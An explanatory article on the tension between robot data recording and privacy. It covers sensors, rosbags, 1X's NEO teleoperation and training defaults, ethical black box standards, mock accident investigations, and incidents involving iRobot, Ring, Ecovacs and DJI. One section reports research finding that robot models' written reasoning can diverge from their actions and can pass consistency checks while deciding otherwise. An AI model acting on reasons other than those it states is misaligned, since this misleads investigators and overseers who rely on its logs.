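# Recording everything versus privacy in household and service robots

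## What household and service robots record

Household and service robots do physical work around people who have no training in robotics. They clean floors, carry medicines through hospitals, deliver meals along pavements and, in the newest designs, fold laundry. They need cameras, microphones and other sensors to move safely, and many store some of the sensor data or send it to the manufacturer. These recordings can show why a robot hurt someone or reveal that an employee misused the machine, but they also capture people's private lives. Much of the footage shows bystanders, meaning anyone recorded who did not buy or set up the robot, such as a guest, child, cleaner, patient or passer-by.

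### The machines and their sensors

The most familiar household robot is the vacuum cleaner. ROMO, a vacuum that the drone maker DJI brought to Europe in late October 2025, navigates with fisheye cameras and lidar, which measures distance by laser light. Its sensor technology comes from DJI's drones, according to DroneXL (2025). Moxi, a wheeled, one-armed robot from Diligent Robotics, also uses cameras and lidar as it carries medicines and laboratory samples past patients and visitors in American hospitals. Robot.com, formerly Kiwibot, became known for small delivery robots and now also sells a wheeled humanoid that packs orders and loads boxes, according to *Delivery robot startup Robot.com bets its next act on wheeled humanoids* (Popa, 2026). A delivery robot's cameras point at the street, so nearly everyone they film is a bystander.

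Home humanoids are the newest group and carry the most sensors. The main example is NEO, made by the company 1X. 1X's product page, *NEO*, lists two 8.85-megapixel fisheye cameras running at 90 frames a second, four microphones that can single out sound from one direction, and motion sensors along the limbs. NEO's hands also have touch sensing and force control, Vargas (2026) reported in *Home robots can already walk*. Iron, a humanoid from the Chinese carmaker Xpeng, has more extensive touch sensing, with 1,500 touch sensors, and the company's co-president expects it in homes in one to two years, according to Poultney (2026) in *Xpeng humanoid robot makes 'ominous' public debut*.

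A robot moving among people has to keep these sensors on to avoid collisions and track its position. NEO walks at 1.4 metres a second, about the pace of an adult. If the two walk straight towards each other, the gap shrinks by 2.8 metres a second, or 1.4 metres during a half-second loss of sensor data. Touch sensors alone would not prevent a collision, because they detect a person only on contact. The robot's estimate of its position also drifts as small errors in each step add up, and it needs fresh views of walls and furniture to correct that estimate.

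A robot can keep its balance without microphones, but it needs them to take spoken orders. In the launch statement *1X NEO Home Robot Order Today*, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) promise that NEO listens and responds only when appropriate, because its software detects when someone is addressing it. The software must already be processing the sound of the room to detect this.

A robot can be useful as a sensor without moving. *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) describes how 1X employees have taken home robot heads that failed factory inspection and use them, without bodies, to control their televisions and houses by voice. A parked robot with its cameras and microphones on can sense as much of a room as those heads do.

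Sensing and recording are separate steps, and most of the opportunities to protect privacy come between them. A robot must sense all the time to operate safely, but that doesn't mean anyone has to keep the data. The robot can use a camera frame to avoid a chair and discard the frame a moment later, or hold it briefly in a rolling buffer, which is storage of fixed size in which new data continually overwrite the oldest.

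### One spilled glass, four records

Suppose a household humanoid robot is carrying a glass of water to the table at 18:42 when the glass slips and the water runs into a guest's laptop. Four kinds of record could preserve the event, and they differ considerably in what they explain and whose privacy they expose.

A **raw recording** is video, audio or depth data stored as the sensors captured it. Compressed video still counts, since compressing it makes the file smaller without interpreting the images. Here the video shows the fingers closing, the glass tilting and the guest jumping up. It also shows a bank letter on the table and a child in pyjamas, and the audio includes the family's conversation before the glass fell.

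**Derived data** are what software extracts from raw recordings, such as "glass, 30 centimetres from left hand", "person seated, 1.1 metres ahead", a body pose or a floor map. They take up far less room than the recordings and look more harmless, but they can still identify people. Sony could not sell its robot dog AIBO in Illinois, whose Biometric Information Privacy Act covers the kind of face recognition AIBO used, according to TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025). Derived data can also be wrong. If the software mistakes a wet glass for a dry mug, the derived data will contain that error, and only the video can correct it.

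The **decision log** is a time-stamped record of the robot's commands, chosen actions, movements, forces, faults and software version. For the spill, it might include a command to grip with 6 newtons of force, a measured grip of 3.5 newtons, a slip warning a fifth of a second later, and arm movement that continued despite the warning. An engineer could see from this that the hand applied less force than the software commanded, which the video would not show. The ethical black box, a proposed robot counterpart of the aircraft flight data recorder, would preserve such entries. The decision log is the least intimate record of the accident because it contains no pictures or voices, but months of entries reveal habits, such as when somebody gets up at night or when the house is empty.

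The **session log** records who connected to the robot or opened its data, when, and what they did. Suppose it shows that a remote operator, a person who sees through the robot's cameras and steers it from elsewhere, was connected from 18:40 to 18:51. That changes the case, because a person was guiding the robot's hand when the glass slipped. Suppose it also shows that a support engineer opened the video the next morning and copied forty seconds of it. The guest, who did not agree to any of this, might well want to know about that too, and so might the owner.

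### Rosbags

Engineers often store a robot's different records together. Many research and commercial robots run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a free software framework in which separate programs exchange messages over named channels. For example, one program publishes camera images, another publishes the positions of people detected in those images, and a third publishes motor commands. A recording tool can subscribe to every channel and write each message, with its time, to a single file called a bag, or rosbag.

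A rosbag is valuable because an engineer can play it back. Playback sends the recorded messages to the robot's software in their original order and at their original pace, as if the glass were being spilled again. The engineer can then change the grip controller and see whether the new version would have reacted to the slip in time. Without playback, a fault that appears once a month in one kitchen is very hard to find. However, the recorded events stay the same whatever the new software commands, so the engineer needs simulation or a real test to find out what would have happened next.

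Of these records, the rosbag is the worst for privacy. A full one contains the raw recordings, the derived data and much of the decision log, all timestamped by the same clock, so anyone who has the file can match the robot's movements to the faces and voices around it. It is also an ordinary file, so unless the company's own systems log each copy, an engineer can put one on a laptop without leaving an entry in a session log, and it can leak from there. Engineers can limit the recording to a few channels, but they have to guess in advance which ones the fault will involve, and when they don't know the cause, it is tempting to record them all.

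### What companies keep records for

Companies have four main reasons to keep what a robot records, and the reasons call for different things.

To operate, a robot needs its live sensor data for the fraction of a second in which it acts on them, and a floor map for as long as the layout of the home stays the same. Repair requires recordings of the minutes around a fault, kept until someone has fixed it. Teaching the robot's software new skills works better with large and varied collections of video from real homes, so a company has little reason ever to delete them. For oversight, an owner, regulator or court needs the decision log and the session log to check what the robot, its operator and its maker did, and needs raw recordings mostly from around incidents.

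Nothing in a video file limits its use to the purpose it was recorded for, and the same is true of a map. Amazon's household robot Astro sends mapping information from its navigation sensors to the cloud, where Amazon uses it to build the map the robot navigates by and to improve "Amazon's services". The map contains no images or video, and Amazon encrypts it on its way to the cloud. Even so, Amazon can use a plan of someone's home, made for navigation, for a second purpose that has no obvious limit.

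A recording made for one purpose can be reused for another. Footage that a company collected for training may contain the only view of an accident, and a rosbag from a repair may make good training material. Kathleen McGee, a lawyer who once headed the internet and technology bureau of the New York Attorney General's office, told TechRadar that data a user believes is private may become the subject of a subpoena or search warrant. She also said that training differs from the other purposes because once a company has trained a model on someone's sensitive data, "it is virtually impossible to completely unwind". A company can delete a repair file when the repair is done, but deleting a training video does not change a model already trained on it. A household therefore has the most to lose when a recording made for another purpose is used for training, and that reuse has to be prevented before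 the training run.

### The NEO arrangement

1X has built the reuse of recordings into its NEO robot. The company opened orders on 28 October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month. When the Wall Street Journal's Joanna Stern tried NEO that month, a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled it throughout. The robot took two minutes to fold a shirt and nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher. Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025) quotes Stern calling the buyer's privacy the "hidden cost".

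1X has since put more emphasis on autonomy, and a later version of its product page describes NEO as working autonomously by default. If NEO cannot do a chore, the owner schedules a session with a "1X Expert", a remote operator who does it through the robot. The operator's view of the laundry, for example, is then used both to do the chore and to train the robot.

Bernt Børnich, 1X's founder and chief executive, told Stern, "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better," DroneXL reported. According to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, he treats privacy as a sliding scale on which owners who share more data get a robot that works better. Daring Fireball's writer called the training argument a scam and doubted that the robot would ever reach any practical autonomy. If that is right, customers give up their privacy for nothing.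 Even if customers do get a better robot in return, as Børnich claims, the scale is flawed because the owner's choice also determines how much privacy guests and cleaners have.

An operator can take control of a 1X robot only with the owner's approval, and the owner decides through an app when and for which tasks, The Jerusalem Post reported. The robot can blur people so that the operator does not see them, and owners can mark no-go zones. According to The Robot Report, the company has also promised no-go zones and blurred faces. These are sensible measures, but they mostly govern what an operator sees and does during a session. For anyone worried about what happens to the footage later, it matters more whether 1X also blurs the video it stores.

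The company promised much less in its written launch terms than it did to the press. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), dated the day before the launch, covers website visits, payments, cookies and job applications but does not mention the robot's cameras or microphones. It sets no fixed retention period, only criteria such as how long the information "remains relevant" and the company's business interest in keeping it. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) require customers to consent to that policy and make the two documents the entire agreement about the pre-order. Neither mentions blurring, no-go zones or the owner's approval of operators. The terms also describe product information on the website as a general illustration that carries no warranty. A customer who paid the $200 deposit on these terms had no contractual promise about what the robot would record.

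That may change at the point of sale, when buyers must accept separate Terms of Sale. 1X gives more detail in its FAQ, quoted by TechRadar, which says that the company uses data from real-world tasks to improve NEO's abilities and safety, and does not build profiles of customers or sell the data. Owners can opt out, but their recordings are used for training unless they do. TechRadar asked its WhatsApp followers what they thought of a robot that learns from in-home data. Even among these gadget enthusiasts, only 48 of the 870 who answered were happy to let the training happen in their homes, as the default assumes. Another 340 called the idea awful and a total breach of privacy, and 409 were unsure but liked the thought of a robot housekeeper. The respondents were self-selected, so the poll is weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

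Reports conflict on whether NEO has reached customers, probably because the factory started production well before deliveries. 1X aims to build 10,000 robots in the first year at its plant in Hayward, California, but the robots were going to internal testing before any customer deliveries, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*. In 1X's *NEO Factory*, Børnich wrote about expanding the home-testing programme among the company's employees. On 3 November 2026, Koetsier still called NEO "upcoming" and repeated the chief executive's promise that robots would be in homes before the end of the year. So the people who have lived with NEO so far appear to be mostly 1X staff, and its privacy arrangements have not yet been tested in many ordinary households.

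### How much data a day produces

The records differ greatly in size. A robot with four cameras, each producing compressed video at 4 megabits a second, a modest rate for high-definition video, would produce 2 megabytes a second in total, or about 58 gigabytes in an eight-hour working day. NEO's two cameras would produce half that at the same rate. Without compression, at one byte per pixel, they would produce 58 gigabytes in 36 seconds.

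A decision log might store ten entries a second of one kilobyte each. NEO's body has 75 degrees of freedom (separate directions in which a joint can move), and at four bytes per number, the position, speed and force for all of them fit into 900 bytes. Eight hours of entries come to 288 megabytes, or about 0.3 gigabytes. The video is 200 times as large, and a year of the decision log takes up less space than two days of video.

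The sheer size of the video won't force companies to delete it. An ordinary two-terabyte drive holds nearly five weeks of video, and a company that wants training data has a reason to pay for more storage. The decision log is small enough to keep for every robot and every hour, and it explains much of what a robot did without including pictures of the people around it. But it would not show the guest's laptop under the water, or a child who had run in front of the robot a second earlier. Seeing those requires the video, which also shows the bank letter and the pyjamas. Since storage costs won't determine what is kept, somebody has to decide which records should exist, how long to keep them, and who may see them.

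## What a full record lets investigators find out

The best argument for keeping records is that an accident may be impossible to explain without them. If a household robot hurts someone and the only witness is a toddler, investigators have little evidence except the robot's own data. *The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) therefore proposes that robots carry a device that continuously records sensor data and the robot's internal status. UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* adds that the law should require the device, because finding out what a robot was doing just before an accident is otherwise "more or less impossible".

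Robot recorders are modeled on the flight recorder, which larger aircraft have carried since 1958. Modern flight recorders track more than 1,000 measurements and typically keep the latest 17 to 25 hours, while a car's event recorder may keep as little as 30 seconds. Household robots arguably need recorders more than factory robots do, because factory robots usually work inside safety cages with trained operators. Accident statistics for household and service robots hardly exist. In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) mention that a security robot bruised a child's leg in a shopping mall, an accident they know about only because the national press reported it.

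The public seems to want self-driving cars to keep records. Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues cite a survey in *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour* about an empty self-driving car that hits a girl crossing the road alone, with no eyewitnesses. 73% of respondents expected a ban on driving software that could not recall such a collision, and 12% did not. People might answer differently about a robot that records in their home.

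### The draft standard

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a first draft of an open standard. The draft's basic rule is that data flow only from the robot to the box, so the recorder cannot affect what the robot does. Winfield and colleagues would also like robots to answer the question "Why did you just do that?", but they concede in a footnote that a robot consulting its own box to do so would break the rule.

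The box holds three types of record. A single metadata record names the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person to contact. A second record, which the draft calls "data data", gives the number of stored entries and the dates of the oldest and newest. The rest are robot data records, which describe what the robot sensed and did. They are kept in a rolling buffer whose size depends on the available storage. If nobody switches the robot off after an accident, it will keep overwriting the evidence, and the draft describes no way to stop this.

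A robot data record can include both the value the software set for each motor and the value the motor actually reached. Comparing the two revealed the weak grip in the spilled-glass example. Other fields hold touch and distance readings, battery level, Wi-Fi status, typed or spoken commands, microphone clips and still images from the cameras. Another field stores the robot's decision as a number, and the manufacturer can choose to include a reason in words. In the draft's example, a wheeled robot turns left and logs the reason "obstacle detected". Anyone can check that reason against the data, because two of the robot's eight infrared sensors show higher readings than the others at that moment.

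Almost all of these fields are optional. A robot data record must include its size, the date, the time and a checksum, but it doesn't have to include anything about the robot's behaviour, so a manufacturer could follow the draft and still produce a box that is useless to investigators. The advantages of this flexibility are that a toy without cameras can meet the same standard as a care robot, and a manufacturer can leave out sound and pictures.

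The checksum is a short code calculated from a record's contents that shows whether the data have been corrupted. The draft specifies a non-cryptographic one, so anyone who alters an entry can calculate a new code to match. The checksum can therefore reveal errors caused by a failing memory chip, but detecting deliberate changes by a manufacturer would require a tamper-evident log. The draft also needs basic corrections. For example, it calls for a 64-bit code but provides eight hexadecimal characters, which hold only 32 bits.

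The suggested recording rates are too slow for the newest robots. Under the draft, robots would log movements and short-range sensors about once every two seconds and save a camera image every ten. 1X's NEO can walk 2.8 metres in two seconds, and a glass can slip from a robot's hand in a fraction of that time. Flight recorders take several readings a second. One still image every ten seconds would usually show who was in the room, but the images would also expose a great deal of family life. At the file size in the draft's example, eight hours of images take up about 0.9 gigabytes, compared with about 14 gigabytes for one camera's compressed video.

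In *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box*, a blog post accompanying the draft, Winfield (2022) called the standard incomplete because it covers only the data and their format. The draft does not specify who may open the box. It has a field for the organisation that operates the robot but none for a remote operator's session, although a manufacturer could add one in the fields left for its own use.

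### The woman on the kitchen floor

In their 2020 paper, Winfield and colleagues work through a fictional accident to show how investigators would use the box. Rose, an older woman in a retirement complex, climbs on a chair to reach a high cupboard, slips and falls. A neighbour finds her on the floor some time later. Rose's assistance robot should have called for help, but it has raised no alarm and is wandering around the flat.

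Most of the questions an investigator would ask about the robot do not require video.

| Question | Record that answers it | Is video needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Did the robot detect Rose? | Derived data on people nearby, with the robot's position | Only if she should have been in view and the software registered nobody |
| Did it classify her as fallen? | Derived data on her body pose | Only to find out why the software got it wrong |
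| Did it try to call for help? | Decision log, including network status | No |
| Was somebody steering it remotely? | Session log | No |
| Did it knock her over? | Decision log of movements and forces | Probably, to show whether she fell before or after the contact |

In the story, the box contains no entry for Rose's fall, which could mean that the robot was in another room or that its sensors had failed. Other entries narrow the possibilities. They show that data from the camera and navigation sensors were faulty, and that the robot had repeatedly lost its connection to the flat's home hub over the previous 24 hours, including around the time she fell.

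The investigators then draw a why-because graph, a diagram that links each event to its causes. To test a link, they ask whether the later event would still have happened without the earlier one. The graph shows two separate accidents. The first was Rose's fall, which happened because she slipped while reaching for the cupboard and had nothing to do with the robot. The second was the missing alarm, where several safeguards failed together. Rose was too weak to call out to a robot more than two metres away, the robot's sensors were damaged, and the smart home's sensor data could not reach it. She had also forgotten her alarm bracelet, but it would not have helped because it depended on the same hub.

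The box showed that the sensor data were faulty, but not why. The investigators learned the probable cause from the cleaner, who had been wiping the robot with disinfectant as the retirement complex required. The story is invented, so its writers could put the right entries in the box. It shows how records and testimony could fit together, but not how often a real box would contain what investigators need.

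*Role-Play as Responsible Robotics* (Webb, Dumitru and colleagues, 2021) includes a variation in which Rose has bruises on her legs that suggest the robot hit her. Video is much more valuable in this case, because force readings could show when the robot touched something, but not whether Rose was standing or already on the floor. Derived data on her pose might show this, but would be unreliable if the cameras were faulty. A minute of video from around the contact might settle the matter, or at least show how bad the camera images were.

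### The mock investigations

RoboTIPS, a research project that includes Winfield and Jirotka, tested the black box by staging accidents and asking outsiders to investigate them. It staged the fall first, in Bristol in April 2022, with a Pepper humanoid robot. Five colleagues played the injured resident (now called Ross), the neighbour, the paramedic, the cleaner and the house manager. Only the person playing Ross knew the whole plot. Two investigators with no prior knowledge inspected the scene, questioned the witnesses and read the robot's log. According to Winfield, they worked out the robot's role even though the testimony was not always reliable. A second pair, with expertise in accident investigation and robot safety, did the same in July 2022.

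The next case, in June 2023, involved psychological harm. A girl had become attached to a robot dog, and a software virus changed its behaviour. For ethical reasons, the team staged only the investigation. The investigators used testimony and the log to find the cause of the change.

The most informative exercise used a powered suit instead of a household robot. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) invented a warehouse worker, Paul, who wears the suit to lift boxes. Paul scuffles with a co-worker, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul then resumes work without a supervisor, a box drops on his face, and colleagues find him unconscious. The recorder took 12 readings a second, including the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. It was also meant to record muscle signals, but a real, unplanned fault on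 the day prevented this.

Mike accused Paul of pushing him with the suit's extra strength. The log showed no arm movement at the time, which suggested that Paul had not, but the investigators had low confidence in this without the muscle data. The elbow readings might also have missed a shove from the shoulder. The investigators were much more certain about the second accident. Every reading dropped to zero when the box fell, so they correctly concluded that the suit had lost power.

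The paper calls the zeros "clear and unambiguous" evidence of the power loss, but its discussion acknowledges that a failed recorder could produce the same zeros. It recommends adding a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is switched on and working. This is a simple way to resolve a serious ambiguity, and the entry contains no personal information.

These exercises show that people who did not build a robot can use its log to reconstruct an accident, but not how much the log helped, because no comparison team investigated the same accident without one. The project's members also designed both the recorder and the accidents. A fairer test would give one team only the testimony, a second the testimony and the decision log, and a third the testimony, the log and the video.

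### Blame, near misses and remote operators

The powered-suit exercise also shows how a log can protect someone from unfair blame. Paul's manager thought Paul had lost control of the suit because he was upset after the scuffle, which would have been easy to believe without the log. Paul did break the company's safety rules by working alone, but he did not cause the suit to lose power. The researcher M. C. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a human operator is blamed for a failure largely outside their control. A care worker standing beside a malfunctioning robot could easily be blamed in this way. A log can also clear a robot, as it helped to do in Rose's case, so a manufacturer confident in its product has good reason to want one.

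Records are also useful when nobody has been hurt. England's National Health Service receives more than two million reports of safety incidents a year, and about 50,000 of these involve moderate or severe harm or death. The other 97.5% are chances to fix a problem before it does serious damage. Robotics has no similar reporting system. To study warning signs of accidents with humanoids in industry, *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) had to assemble 126 events from research papers, company demonstrations and online videos. Half came from the online videos, and people tend to post spectacular failures. Decision logs would also capture minor failures, such as a hand that slips and recovers, and manufacturers could share those entries without sharing any pictures.

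Detecting abuse by remote operators depends mainly on the session log. An operator who watches someone undress through a robot's cameras may give the robot few commands, so the decision log would show little. The session log would show that the operator was connected, and the robot's position would show that it was outside the bathroom. A company could also automatically flag any session outside the times the owner had approved. Video would prove what the operator saw, but keeping it would create another copy of images that the victim wants nobody to have. None of the RoboTIPS exercises involved a remote operator, so no trial of this kind has yet shown that the records would expose an abusive one.

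### When a robot's reasons are unreliable

The draft standard's reason field works well for robots that follow explicit rules. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes software that ranks principles such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property" and chooses the action that violates them least. If the log records which principle determined the choice, it contains the actual reason.

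Many newer robots instead run on vision-language-action models, neural networks that produce movements from camera images and an instruction in words. Some of these models write out a plan before they move, and a manufacturer could copy that plan into the reason field. The plan would read like an explanation, but the robot's movements may depend little on it.

A robot can write a correct plan and then make the wrong movement. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that has to put soup and butter in a basket. It writes that it will pick up the soup, then grasps the cream cheese. A log that contained only the plan would not show this mistake. In the paper's experiments, the written plans were 100% accurate on familiar tasks, and most failures came from movements that did not carry out the plan. The paper's method generates several possible movements, simulates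 the result of each, and has a second model select the one that best matches the plan. This improved task success by 8% on familiar tasks. The same check could help detect failures if the robot logged whenever no movement matched the plan.

Even a plan that matches the movement may be a rationalisation. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) tested a driving model on 200 scenes before and after training that rewarded better driving. After training, the model often predicted a better path even when its written reasoning was no better or was worse. They then built a critic, a second model that checks whether the scene, the reasoning and the action agree, and used it to train the driving model. This made the reasoning more consistent, but they acknowledge that a model can pass every such check and still choose its action by a process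 other than its written reasoning.

A better test is to change the model's input or reasoning and see whether its action changes. If a car's model writes that it is changing lanes because of a fallen tree, researchers can edit the tree out of the image and run the model again. If it still changes lanes, the tree was not the reason. *Fast ECoT* (2025) uses a related method for robot arms. It cuts the model's written reasoning short, makes the model act at once, and measures how far that action differs from the one it would have taken after finishing. When the researchers removed the reasoning entirely, the action changed relatively little, which suggests that much of the action did not depend on the reasoning.

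Investigators could run the same tests after an accident, but only with the exact images that the model received and the same version of the software. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) also describes a model's complete inputs as necessary for reconstructing an incident. For a household robot, those inputs include pictures of the home. The need for exact inputs is probably the strongest argument for keeping raw recordings, and it gets stronger as more robots run on these models. But it applies only to recordings from around the time of an incident, because investigators don't need to rerun the model on uneventful periods.

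### Why more data does not always help

Rose's robot had been losing its connection for a day before she fell, and it had asked aloud for help. The warning was in the log, but nobody read it. The investigators recommended that the robot alert a maintenance engineer instead of Rose, which would have helped her more than additional recording.

Even a small log can be hard to read. The investigators of the powered-suit accident struggled with 12 readings a second and asked for software to plot or replay them. At ten entries a second, NEO's joints alone would produce 2,250 readings a second. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) recommends logging all the data from a run, ideally with lossless sensor recordings, and calls for software that can reconstruct the scene in 3D and let engineers scroll through time. Without such tools, a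 full record mostly benefits the manufacturer, which may be the only party able to interpret it.

A log can also mislead people because it looks objective. The investigators in the powered-suit exercise thought that reading the data first would have helped them ask witnesses better questions, but they saw a risk that it would bias them, since a log records only part of what happened. Salvini and colleagues warn that judges may trust a machine's record too readily, and point out that UK courts presume a computer was working properly unless someone shows otherwise. They give the example of a carmaker that tries to limit its liability by setting its drowsiness alarm to go off at the first sign of tiredness. A court could then take the logged alarm as proof that the driver was dangerously tired.

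### Safety inquiries and blame

Aviation relies on people's honest accounts as well as its recorders. According to the 2020 paper by Winfield and colleagues, information gathered in a major accident investigation may be used only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or pursue legal claims. Airlines also commonly separate their safety teams from line management. The purpose is to let people describe their mistakes honestly, since a mechanic who expects to lose their job over a mistake has reason to keep quiet about it.

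From the start, Winfield and Jirotka wanted the ethical black box both to reveal the causes of accidents and to help establish accountability and responsibility. These purposes conflict. If every log can be used in court, a manufacturer has a reason to record as little as possible, and the draft standard would let it record almost nothing. But if logs are reserved for safety research, an injured guest could lose the best evidence for a compensation claim.

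A reasonable compromise would let investigators keep confidential what a cleaner or remote operator tells them, along with any near misses that people report voluntarily, but still let the injured person obtain the robot's log. People may be less candid if a court can read what they said, but a robot will log events the same way regardless. Its manufacturer might design it to record less, however, so the compromise works only if the important fields are compulsory.

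An investigation also needs someone independent to run it. Winfield and colleagues found no equivalent of an air accident investigation branch for household and service robots, and doubted that Britain's workplace and care regulators had the expertise. They proposed a team with an independent leader, independent specialists, a manager from the place where the accident happened and a senior engineer from the manufacturer. Where no such team exists, the family has to ask the manufacturer what happened, even though it holds the log and may be at fault.

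## How recordings of private life cause harm

A manufacturer that stores a robot's recordings has to let some employees, and often contractors, open them. Two of the best-documented privacy failures in home devices began with people whose jobs gave them that access. In other cases, strangers broke in over the internet, a husband used his own household's app, or a company reserved the right to keep what its customers had deleted. A safeguard against one of these may not prevent another. A stronger password, for example, does not stop an employee who already has permission to view the recordings.

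### Employees and contractors

iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum, trains its software on pictures of real homes so that the robot can recognise obstacles. To collect them, it gave development versions of the vacuum to employees and outside testers, and the robots filmed as they cleaned. The pictures went to iRobot's servers and then to labelling companies such as Scale AI, as the reporter Eileen Guo explained in Marketplace's *How private images captured by a robot vacuum ended up online*. Scale AI received over two million of them, according to HotHardware, and paid workers in poorer countries to mark what each one contained.

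In a 2020 project, some of those workers, in Venezuela, posted at least 15 of the pictures to social media groups where they discussed their work. One showed a woman on the toilet and another a child. MIT Technology Review revealed the leak in December 2022. Its 2023 follow-up, *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook*, notes that the labellers could see people's faces. The labellers had legitimate access to the pictures, so better protection against hackers would not have helped. iRobot could have removed people from the pictures before sending them out, and the labelling system could have made copying harder. Removing people would have been the stronger protection, because a worker can always photograph a screen.

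iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI soon after the magazine asked about the pictures. It says that it notified the people who appeared in the 15 images, but it did not answer when asked whether it would notify the other participants. Those participants can't know whether workers shared pictures of them too, since the magazine saw only the images that somebody passed on to it.

The second case concerns a company's own staff. Ring, which Amazon owns, sells home security cameras. The cameras don't move, but customers put them in bedrooms, bathrooms and nurseries, which a household robot would also enter. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, sued Ring in 2023. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023), Ring gave every employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine access to every customer's videos until September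 2017, whether or not their work required it. The company stored the videos unencrypted, and until July 2017 anyone with access could download them freely.

Between June and August 2017, one Ring employee watched thousands of recordings from the cameras of at least 81 women, often for an hour or more a day. He looked for cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom" and "Master Bathroom". When a colleague reported him, her supervisor replied that it was "normal" for an engineer to view so many accounts. The supervisor escalated the report only after noticing that all the videos the man watched were of "pretty girls". Ring then dismissed him.

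Ring had no basic system for detecting improper viewing until February 2019, so it does not know how many other employees did the same. A session log would have recorded each viewing, but the supervisor's first reaction suggests that a log alone would have helped little, because someone also has to read it and be willing to question a colleague.

Ring settled the case for $5.8 million, so no trial tested the FTC's allegations. The FTC later sent customers 117,044 refunds averaging about $48.

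### Strangers

Between January 2019 and March 2020, outsiders also broke into the devices of more than 55,000 US Ring customers by trying passwords stolen from other websites or by guessing passwords at high speed. Some used the cameras' speakers to shout racist slurs at children, sexually proposition people, and threaten a family with physical harm unless it paid a ransom, according to the FTC. Ring had introduced two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, in May 2019, but customers had to turn it on themselves, and fewer than 2% did so that year.

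An intruder who takes over a robot can also drive it around. In May 2024, Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, was watching television when his family's Ecovacs vacuum started making noises like a broken radio. The app showed that a stranger was using its camera and remote control. Swenson changed the password and restarted the robot, but a voice from its speaker then began shouting racist abuse in front of his 13-year-old son. On the same day, somebody used another Ecovacs vacuum to chase a dog around a home in Los Angeles, according to ABC News' *Hackers take control of robot vacuums in multiple cities, yell racial slurs* (2024). Swenson was glad the intruder had been loud, because the family kept the robot on the same floor as the shower his younger children used, and a quiet intruder could have watched them unnoticed.

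Ecovacs thought the intruder had probably used a password stolen from another website. The camera also required a four-digit PIN, but only the phone app checked it, not the server or the robot, so a skilled intruder could bypass it. Two security researchers had warned Ecovacs about this flaw before revealing it at a conference in December 2023. Nobody has established that the intruder used it, but it would explain how they reached the camera.

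When Swenson complained, an Ecovacs employee told him three or four times that he should have a video of the incident. Swenson had been more concerned that the robot might be recording his family. The company later said it had identified the intruder's IP address, so it evidently had some record of the connection. If Swenson had been able to see a session log, he would not have had to persuade a sceptical company that the intrusion was real.

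A log on the company's servers would still miss some intrusions. In *We hacked a robot vacuum, and could watch live through its camera*, Fell (2024) describes a test on an Ecovacs vacuum with the permission of its owner, Sean Kelly. From a park in Brisbane, Fell used a phone to connect by Bluetooth to the robot, which was on the fourth floor of an office building. Fell and the security researcher who had found the flaw, who was in Berlin, then watched Kelly make coffee. The sound that normally warns people that the camera is in use did not play, and the intrusion left no trace on the robot. To record an attack like this, the robot would need to write its session log somewhere its main computer cannot alter, since the intruder controls that computer.

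Owners can't easily tell which robots are safe, because a security certificate may not cover attacks by skilled hackers. The testing company TÜV Rheinland had certified Kelly's model as secure. When Fell asked why its tests had not covered the flaws, the company replied that the flaws were within "the scope of professional hacking attacks".

One mistake on a manufacturer's server can expose a fleet of robots. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer in Barcelona, wanted to steer a DJI ROMO vacuum with a games controller, and used an AI coding tool to work out how it communicated with DJI's servers. The servers treated Azdoufal as the owner of about 7,000 vacuums. The Verge was the first to report the flaw, in a February 2026 article that Digitpatrox republished as *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*. During a nine-minute demonstration for the reporter, Azdoufal's laptop found 6,700 DJI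 devices in 24 countries and collected more than 100,000 of their messages. With only the serial number of a robot belonging to the reporter's colleague, Azdoufal could see which room it was cleaning and obtain an accurate floor plan of the colleague's home.

The server had failed to check whether each user had permission to see each robot's data. DJI pointed out that it encrypted the data on the way to its servers, but encryption didn't help because the server itself was giving the data to the wrong person. About half an hour before the demonstration, DJI had told The Verge in a statement that it had resolved the problem the week before. By late February, the company had also fixed a separate flaw that let users view their own robot's video without the PIN, according to DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026).

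The DJI flaw exposed many more homes than the known Ecovacs intrusions, but there is much less evidence that it hurt anyone. Azdoufal reported that he could look and listen through the robots, and said that a friend had helped to test this. DJI had blocked that access before the demonstration, so the reporter saw strangers' data but no video from their homes. DJI said that nearly all the activity it found came from researchers testing their own devices, with "only a handful of potential exceptions". Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, calls the robots a "global surveillance network". Someone could have used the flaw that way, but there is no evidence that anyone did so on that scale.

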